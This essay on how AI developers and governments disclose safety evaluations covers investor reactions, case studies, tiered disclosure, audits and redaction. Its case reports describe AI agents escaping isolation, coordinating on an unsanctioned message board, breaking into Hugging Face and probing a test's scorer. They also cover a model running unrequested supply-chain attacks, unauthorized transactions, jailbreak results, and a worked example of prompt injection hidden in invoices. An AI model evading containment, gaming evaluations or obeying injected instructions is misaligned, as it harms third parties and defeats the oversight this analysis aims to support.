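If investors in AI companies behave the same way, they should care most about serious flaws that the developer can't fix. But share prices put pressure only on listed companies, and one model's jailbreak rate matters little to a company the size of Google. Investors in a privately owned developer can still read its cards before they put in more money. Even among software vendors, the reaction was weakest in 2003 and 2004, and Telang and Wattal suggest that vulnerability announcements may have become commonplace. Jailbreaks may already be commonplace too, since nearly every careful tester finds some.

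Share prices reflect what investors expected buyers to do, so they don't show that buyers left. Telang and Wattal mention one case in which customers may have left. In late 2004, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that users were leaving Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Firefox because of Explorer's many flaws, and nearly eight million people downloaded Firefox between September and November. Switching browsers was free and took a few minutes. A company that has built its products around one AI model would find it much harder to switch.

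The study also shows why a vendor might prefer to say nothing. Investors did not react measurably better when the vendor had found the vulnerability itself than when an outsider had. Telang and Wattal suggest that vendors may do better to fix problems quietly in a later update and announce a patch only if somebody else discloses the weakness. An AI developer that found a new jailbreak in its own testing would have the same incentive to keep quiet.

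Telang and Wattal also checked whether share prices fell further when exploit code was already public. They estimated an extra drop of half a percentage point, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Investors clearly responded to whether a patch existed, and apparently to how serious the weakness was. A vendor can publish both facts without giving anyone a working attack.

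## Case reports: releases and incidents where details were published or withheld

Telang and Wattal could average over 146 vulnerability announcements, but only a handful of AI cases are as well documented, so each has to be considered separately. The relevant facts in each case are what the developer published, what it withheld and why, whether anyone traced an attack to the publication, and whether a buyer acted on it. Nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack to the published details in any of the cases below. One buyer reportedly changed its plans, but because of a chatbot's public behaviour rather than a safety document.

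### GPT-2 and the two students

In February 2019, OpenAI described a language model called GPT-2 but held back the trained weights of the larger versions. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, OpenAI said it did so because people might use them to mass-produce believable fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

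Two master's students at Brown University published their own version in August. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make it pointless to withhold the weights. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected to the length of the delay because software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a vulnerability. The comparison is weak because no patch could stop people from using a text generator to write fake reviews.

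The students tested whether attackers could get the model even though OpenAI had withheld it. They showed that two skilled people with plenty of computing power could reproduce it from OpenAI's published description. By releasing their version, they also gave access to spammers who couldn't train a model themselves.

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI for delaying the release of a model, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they called for more openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. He favored openness both times, which suggests that his position didn't depend on how dangerous he thought the models were.

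When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That is mildly reassuring, but misuse such as fake reviews is hard to trace to a particular model. The case also provides no evidence about buyers, because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report. It published a model card in August and does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. For the first weeks, neither buyers nor attackers had test results from xAI. Within days of the launch, the security company NeuralTrust reported that it had jailbroken Grok 4 without those results, by combining two techniques that were already public.

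According to the theory of voluntary disclosure, buyers should have taken xAI's silence as a bad sign. On July 14, less than a week after Grok 4 came out, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The missing report evidently didn't prevent the deal, but a buyer of that size can ask to see results in private, and the two sides must have begun negotiating before the launch.

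The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, was more hesitant. In *xAI Was About to Land a Major Government Contract. Then Grok Praised Hitler* (2025), Wired reported that the agency dropped xAI from a planned deal after the chatbot's posts on X that July. The agency still signed an agreement with xAI in September. Its officials, like millions of other people, had seen the posts and did not need an evaluation to interpret them.

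### Claude Mythos Preview, a card without a product

In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer the model to the general public. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, selected partners got it first so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before its wider release. Models of this kind can find vulnerabilities that people have overlooked for years in important systems.

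Withholding the model reduced what attackers could do with the card, because someone without access can't try a jailbreak or probe a safeguard, however well the card describes it. It also made the card less useful to ordinary buyers, who couldn't buy the model. The card was more useful to people who had to prepare for similar models. A hospital with no plans to buy from Anthropic could reasonably have read the hacking results and decided to install software updates sooner.

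A card's description of a weakness may still help attackers later, if a newer model that anyone can use has the same weakness. 0DIN found that 11 of its old jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, so some weaknesses do carry over to later models.

Anthropic's partners are the closest thing to buyers in this case. But they used the model itself to find and fix vulnerabilities, so that work can't be credited to the card.

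### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

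A company running many agents can learn from these results that isolation can fail and that agents may then work together, but the results don't include instructions for breaking into anything. Publishing more technical detail would also have been less dangerous here than in most AI cases, because the agents got in through computer systems whose owners could repair them, and more than five weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery and the reports.

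METR also concluded that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Evaluation details can therefore help the model being evaluated. If a tester publishes its scorer's design, a later agent might use it to get a high score without doing the task properly, which would spoil the test for buyers.

The visible reactions came from people other than customers. Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI's admission may have prompted Anthropic to look, although the order of events doesn't prove it. Campaign groups had already asked for an independent investigation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). No customer seems to have announced that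 it left OpenAI because of the three reports.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published many results, withheld the jailbreaks its own search had found, and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. AISI published its own result on September 28. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs.

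An attacker learns no technique from these two numbers. He might conclude that Astra is better at hacking, but OpenAI had already announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. He also can't switch off the filters the way AISI did.

A buyer learns more, because one tester put both models through the same simulation. If AISI ran each model equally often, the percentages imply at least 48 runs of each, and with that many runs a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap may still mislead him about the models' intentions, because only completed attacks counted and Sol may have tried and failed more often. In AISI's later tests on a simulated company network, Sol never broke in and Astra always did.

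Other published results rank the two models the other way round.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Estimated chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections succeeds (OpenAI) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Made unauthorized transactions without an instruction to stop and ask (OpenAI) | 38.0% | 6.8% |

A company whose agent makes payments has good reason to prefer Astra, but one whose agent can change software used by thousands of customers should worry more about the first row. It could limit the agent's access instead of choosing Sol. Scores like these can help buyers without giving attackers instructions, but AISI published its scores 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, too late for the first customers. No company is publicly known to have acted on them.

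### The confidential US framework

In the cases so far, developers decided what to publish, but the US government decided what to publish about its own framework for reviewing frontier models, the most capable ones available. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write a framework within 60 days under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

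It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. That same month, according to Forlini, the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before allowing the models to return. After that, a developer may not feel free to refuse a review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

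The White House announced in early August that it had completed the framework and had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classified the process for measuring models' hacking abilities and the threshold at which a model is covered, though officials may share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order did not classify the framework, which was supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property during a review, and to cover the "trusted partners" who would also get early access. A White House official said that the government had no duty to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

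Some of the contents leaked. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), covered models were closed-source, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, though the last two conditions weren't clearly defined. Developers would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which would make the results more relevant to any buyers who saw them.

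Even these leaks left the framework's scope unclear. Axios' sources said the framework excluded open models, but a day later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry still didn't know which models were covered or who the trusted partners were.

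#### Attempts to obtain it

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with some exemptions. It sued on September 1. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

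The government's first response was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who posted some of the pages, could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The same month, the two sides agreed on producing key documents. The government then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

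That refusal came on October 30. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the government's letter on the small blog Bot Mutiny, breaks down the 60 pages the government withheld.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
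| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The first entry seems inconsistent with what the White House said in August. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so by October the government was treating at least part of the framework as classified. It may have classified the document in the meantime, or the official in August may have spoken imprecisely. The government also claimed it couldn't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

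The review framework does not appear to have been published since. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met with companies about a separate voluntary agreement, the AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists deadlines for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal controls, but it includes nothing about publishing the framework.

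#### The argument over secrecy

A Semafor column made the best short case for the government's secrecy. The columnist argued that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do. In his view, the government has good reason to keep that knowledge private because it could help with attacking and defending computer systems. He conceded that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, and that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars. But he thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding a finished safety test. He argued that no such test exists, that nobody fully understands how language models work, and that no institution can certify one as safe.

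Giving defenders a head start is a serious reason to withhold what reviewers find. If officials discover that a new model can break into a type of power station, they will want to protect those stations before anyone else finds out. The head start is a much weaker reason to withhold the rules for conducting the review. If the tests are still rudimentary, buyers would benefit from knowing that, because they might otherwise assume that a reviewed model is safe.

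The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected on different grounds. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. His objection doesn't depend on whether publication would help buyers choose a model, and security concerns give little reason to reject it. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority was the draft executive order. The government didn't claim that releasing this draft would endanger national security. It relied on privilege, which protects officials' ability to discuss drafts and get legal advice in confidence.

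The Center and 27 other organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left those developers out of its discussions.

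The two sides disagree about less than the rhetoric suggests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the critics quoted by The Daily Signal, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Publishing the benchmark could spoil it as a test or show a foreign government which abilities American officials fear most. The programme's rules are more like a description of methods.

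Some of the rules may still deserve protection. A spy trying to steal an unreleased model would want to know where developers keep it during the review, what the access logs record, and who the trusted partners are, since a partner might be easier to break into than the developer. By Kerckhoffs's principle, security shouldn't depend on hiding the general rules, but it may well depend on hiding particular locations and accounts. Officials could remove those details and publish the rest.

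Secrecy is also a poor way to stop developers from gaming the reviews, because developers have already seen the framework. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic all attended the August meeting about it. Buyers, independent researchers and members of Congress are among those without the framework, and they can't tune a model to pass the reviews.

#### What the secrecy costs buyers

According to CBS News, neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". A buyer can't tell from his statement whether Astra met a demanding standard.

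Suppose half of all models are well protected. If a strict review clears 90% of the well-protected models and 20% of the others, a cleared model has an 82% chance of being well protected. If the review clears every model, the chance stays at 50%. If the government announces that a model has passed, a buyer who doesn't know the standard still can't tell which figure applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the secrecy, comparing AI developers to banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and whose customers need to know that strong standards apply.

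Buyers have also lost other information from the US government. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The centre has lost staff and has no permanent leader, so it may have stopped publishing as much because of disorder as because of policy.

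Foreign testers can fill part of the gap, but only if they have access to the models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies not to share several September releases with AISI until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before that model's launch, but AISI later got to test Mythos 5.2. AISI couldn't have produced the comparison of Astra with Sol before release without access to Astra, and no American agency published one.

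### Why missing traces are weak evidence

These cases don't show that publication is harmless, even though nobody has traced an attack to it, or that it is useless, even though hardly any buyer is known to have reacted. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a report has no reason to name the source, and developers seldom publish comparisons of reported jailbreaks with their own logs, which could reveal it.

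The five releases and incidents are also too few to settle the matter. Suppose publication had led to misuse in all five, and investigators had a 5% chance each time of finding the link and making it public. There would still be a 77% chance that no link became public (0.95⁵). Even if investigators had a 20% chance each time, the chance that no link became public would be about a third.

Buyers also rarely explain their decisions publicly. A company that rejects a model because of its safety results may still want a good price from the same developer next year, and may not want to tell attackers which model it chose instead. If 50 companies changed supplier because of a system card, and each had a 1% chance of explaining this publicly, there would be a 61% chance that none did.

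A purchasing committee's minutes could show whether a safety document changed its choice. Government agencies keep such records, and freedom-of-information laws often cover them, but the Protect Democracy case shows how much officials can withhold. Most of the pages they refused to release were about trusted partners, whose names they withheld partly because they came from companies' confidential customer lists.

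## Giving buyers and auditors more detail than the public

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same evaluation. A developer might publish how often an attack succeeded, describe the attack to a large customer under a confidentiality agreement, and show the input itself only to an auditor. This is meant to keep most of the benefit to buyers while giving attackers little they can use. Governments and auditors have begun to write rules for this, and cloud computing companies have done something similar for years.

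### Official guidance on who should see what

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the ministry that houses Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, it says, they should state the purpose of a test, how they ran it, which version and settings they tested, how uncertain the result is, and any conflict of interest. The paper is Canada's contribution to advice on good testing from the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government testing institutes from several countries cooperate.

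ISED then divides readers into three audiences.

| Audience | What to share | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand and judge the result, including how testers built their dataset | Hazardous questions and answers, anything that reveals a jailbreak technique, and much of the test set |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and test institutes | Jailbreak methods, sent securely, and hazardous data after vetting | Hazardous data they have no legitimate need for |
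| Developers or owners of the system | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | Test questions that an impartial third party keeps private, so that nobody trains on them |

The list has no separate category for business buyers. A company that runs its own AI system might count as an owner, but an ordinary customer of a hosted chatbot seems to belong with the public.

ISED wants public descriptions of jailbreak tests to leave out working attacks and anything else that would let a reader infer the technique. This is sensible now that AI agents can turn a research paper into a working attack in half an hour. But evaluators can publish the number of attempts, the testers' level of access and the definition of success, which teach an attacker very little.

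### Reporting templates

Most of the official templates cover tests that resemble an exam. AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. ISED recommends looking at a reporting template from CAISI, the American testing centre, but warns that templates need to stay flexible. These documents give the least help to red teams, who have the hardest decisions about what to withhold.

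*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed checklist, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Among other things, a report should give the exact model version, list which safeguards were on, and include any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

It should also say which scores would count as strong evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, and the developer would need to run more tests.

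STREAM asks for a sample question from each test and shows how to censor one. The sample is about changing a pathogen, but McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen's name, the property to be changed and the laboratory steps. They leave in the approximate length of each missing part and give the question's difficulty (54th percentile), so readers can see how demanding the test is without learning any dangerous biology.

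If a developer has to omit more than this, it can give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. It then loses no marks for the omission. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, notes that several developers already share many details with national institutes.

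STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a badly designed test, so a buyer shouldn't treat a high grade as a sign that the model is safe.

### What the law requires, and what developers may redact

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare different documents for regulators and for companies that build products on the models. Developers must supply technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. For the most powerful models, this includes test results and an account of any red-teaming. The documents for companies cover matters such as permitted uses, technical requirements and training data. The Act's list of required contents for these documents doesn't include red-teaming. But they must explain enough for companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations,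 so they should arguably include any serious known weakness.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers that sign the safety chapter send the AI Office a full safety report on each of their most powerful models. They publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

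California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), focuses on disclosure to the public. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a frontier model. They can redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years.

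New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's approach closely.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's text and adds a requirement for a yearly independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no comparable requirement in the other two states' laws.

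The Illinois auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

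| | Public | Government | Outside auditor or evaluator | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Summary, where necessary | Full safety report and technical documentation | Outside evaluators usually test the most powerful models, under the Code | Separate technical documents |
| California | Summaries, with redactions explained | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | No audit required | Nothing separate |
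| Illinois | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | Unredacted material | Nothing separate |

State officials in Illinois therefore see the same version of the audit report as everyone else. The Act gives them no explicit right to an unredacted copy, but its drafters evidently expected that they might obtain one, because it exempts any copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests. Under ISED's advice, by contrast, a trusted government body could see more than the public.

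Both state laws also leave out most of what worries business buyers. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified type. A developer could comply with both laws without publishing anything about prompt injection in ordinary office work.

### Confidential reports and government purchasing

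Business customers of cloud services often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and sometimes over privacy or reliability. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures they revealed. Companies usually show these reports only to current and prospective customers who agree to keep them confidential, but they can publish a shorter version called SOC 3. This way, thousands of buyers can rely on one audit instead of each testing the service.

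Giving buyers a confidential version, as is done with SOC 2 reports, would suit AI safety, but the reports' current contents suit it less well. An accountant might confirm that only authorized employees can change a chatbot's filters, but wouldn't normally measure how often a jailbreak gets past them. A buyer who accepts a SOC 2 report as proof that a model resists misuse has therefore misunderstood it. An auditor could provide the missing evidence by adding red-team results to the confidential version.

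Governments can also require documents as a condition of buying. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued Memo M-26-04, which lists what federal agencies should request when they buy language models. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can request more, including evaluation results, when they need it. But the memo implements a presidential order against ideological bias, so it focuses mainly on whether answers are truthful and neutral. An agency that wants jailbreak rates after 200 attempts would have to request them on its own initiative.

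Government purchasing can still help other buyers, because a developer that has to write a card for an agency may as well publish it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments also require independent audits, especially for systems used in health care and defence.

### How much confidence an audit provides

An "audit" could mean two weeks of testing or years of access. Brundage, who leads the audit research organization AVERI, and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind of audit was done.

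| Level | Time | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and some internal information |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Internal safety documents, interviews with staff, samples of logs, and the ability to remove every safeguard |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern |
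| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough access to the company's systems, hardware and management to detect active deception |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year with investment. The two higher levels were not yet feasible. Auditors at the lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that is lying, so how much a buyer trusts a finding of no problems should depend on the audit's level.

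Even an accurate audit can mislead. The auditor might test a company's main product and miss a preview version with weaker safeguards, or the developer might relax a filter a week after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. OpenAI admits that it doesn't monitor GPT-6 Astra for unauthorized actions on one interface, which an audit of the main product could easily miss.

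The full report would go to the developer's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that test models, so they could benefit if developers adopted the proposal. But the levels would make it easier to notice when an auditor had done very little.

### What investors learn

Investors have had their own source of information since Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion.

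Before selling shares, a company must warn investors about its risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of its IPO filing's 335 pages to them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI might advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. It also warned that people might get around its safeguards or accidentally disable them, and that the safeguards might become outdated, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

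These warnings are too general to help anyone choose a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of the document repetitive and thought it played down the danger, despite its length. One more specific disclosure is that Anthropic's checks on who its customers are vary between the channels through which people can use its models. An attacker can learn from this that some channels are easier to get through than others, though apparently not which ones, while a buyer can learn to ask how the checks differ.

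The share price may matter more than the filing. In Telang and Wattal's study, software companies lost an average of 0.63% of their value when someone announced a vulnerability. Anthropic reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and 0.63% of that is $12.6 billion. The study is over 20 years old, and investors may react differently to a jailbreak. But even a tenth of that loss would give Anthropic a strong reason to fix serious weaknesses and a reason not to mention them.

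A company listed on the stock market can still share details confidentially with customers. American rules stop listed companies from giving important news to favoured investors first, but make an exception for people who agree to keep it confidential. A large customer could therefore hear about a serious weakness before the public does, though it couldn't legally trade on the news.

### One finding, five readers

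Suppose a red team tests an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. Instructions hidden in the invoices get the agent to change the bank details in 60 of 500 attempts (12%). After the developer adds a filter, the same attacks succeed in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

| Reader | What the reader learns | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The invoices, the agent's logs and which safeguards failed | Build the filter and look for similar attacks |
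| Auditor | The same material, with access to the current version | Repeat the test and check that customers really have the filter |
| Large buyer, under a confidentiality agreement | The kind of attack, the date of the fix, and the rates for settings like its own | Restrict the agent's access, or delay the purchase |
| Small buyer | The public report and its advice on settings | Require a person to approve any change of bank details |
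| Public | The two rates, the number of attempts and who did the testing | Compare the agent with others |

A small buyer that receives 50 such invoices a month should expect six successful attacks a month before the fix and about one every five months afterwards. If an employee also phones the supplier whenever bank details change, most of the remaining attacks will fail too. The most valuable detail for this buyer is therefore the one-sentence advice to make that call, which the developer can safely publish.

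A large buyer may have changed the agent so much that the published rates no longer apply. It could ask the auditor to run the hidden instructions against the buyer's installation and report only the result. This would serve the same purpose as the working demonstrations that CSET recommended, without giving the buyer a copy of the attack.

Attackers who read the public version learn that hidden instructions in invoices used to work fairly often, which many of them would have guessed already.

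The California and Illinois laws would not require the developer to publish any of this, because the fraud is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. If the red team had obtained help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to publish a summary of its assessment, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could see the unredacted version. The large buyer would need less detail than in the invoice case, because it could do little with the information.

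### Leaks

Confidential results can leak just as flaw reports can, and a developer may share its results with far more customers than the number of developers who receive a typical flaw report. If 500 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a document, at least one leak is almost certain.

Such leaks have happened. Microsoft gives security companies early details of vulnerabilities so that they can protect their customers. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching the programme's confidentiality agreement. Microsoft kept the programme going, presumably because it still thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

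The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of when sharing is worth the risk. Publishing a working attack on an unfixable weakness did $20 million of harm, so sharing it with one more recipient who has a 1% chance of leaking it would do $200,000 of harm on average. An ordinary buyer in that example had a 0.5% chance of choosing better and avoiding a $50,000 loss, which is worth $250. For a bank with the same chance of avoiding a $50 million loss, the benefit would be $250,000. On these invented numbers, telling the bank is barely worth the risk, and telling the ordinary buyer clearly isn't. Having an auditor run the attack for the bank would be better still, since it would avoid making another copy.

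Reading rooms also reduce the risk. Illinois lets developers ban note-taking and copying, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. These rules do less to protect a simple technique, because an auditor could remember it.

### Small buyers

A bank can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the red-team results, but a company with ten employees can't. The coalition that asked for the White House framework had a similar worry about smaller developers.

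Giving all customers the same confidential report, as SOC 2 allows, works less well for details of attacks, because an attacker can become a customer by opening an account and accepting the terms. A report that any customer can download is almost public, and the developer should choose its contents accordingly. The developer could check customers' identities before showing them more, although the checks would burden small companies more than large ones.

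Small buyers would probably gain more from better public reports than from access to secret ones. They need comparable results and clear advice about settings, which can be published without revealing a working attack. They could also pool their money through a trade association to commission a test that none of them could afford alone. In the EU, companies of any size that build on a model have a right to technical documents, but businesses that only use a chatbot don't. Nobody appears to have measured whether small buyers choose worse models because they know less than large buyers.

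### Redaction to hide embarrassment

A developer allowed to redact information for safety reasons can also cite safety to hide a mistake. Neither California nor Illinois permits redactions just to avoid embarrassment, but "trade secrets" could cover a great deal, and outsiders can't judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

Anthropic recently published something embarrassing anyway. In February 2026 it produced its first Risk Report under the current version of its safety policy, but the report did not consider the systems that contractors use to rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later report in which the company disclosed that the filters had been off and corrected the February report. A review flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate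 red-teaming, and employees who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

This is weak evidence that developers usually admit such mistakes, since outsiders never hear about the ones companies successfully hide. A news item on the investment platform Webull reports that Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, but the company could change that policy again.

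An auditor is the best check on unnecessary redactions. The part of the Illinois Act that the auditor has to examine includes the redaction rules, so the auditor can compare the published documents with the originals and report any redactions that weren't needed. But the developer decides what to redact from the auditor's report, and no auditor has to check those redactions before publication. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk would break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

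Developers could make redactions easier to judge by following STREAM's example and giving the length and general subject of each missing passage. A missing chemical name is less worrying than three missing pages on how the safeguards performed.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result and prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to a more lenient one.

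Better evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits, which Esther Duflo and three other economists ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much was due to payment alone. A chimney reading is also easier to check than a judgement about a model's safeguards.

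Brundage and colleagues recommend many of the same remedies, including new ways of paying auditors and a body that inspects their work and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit firms, which the Illinois audit rules don't require.

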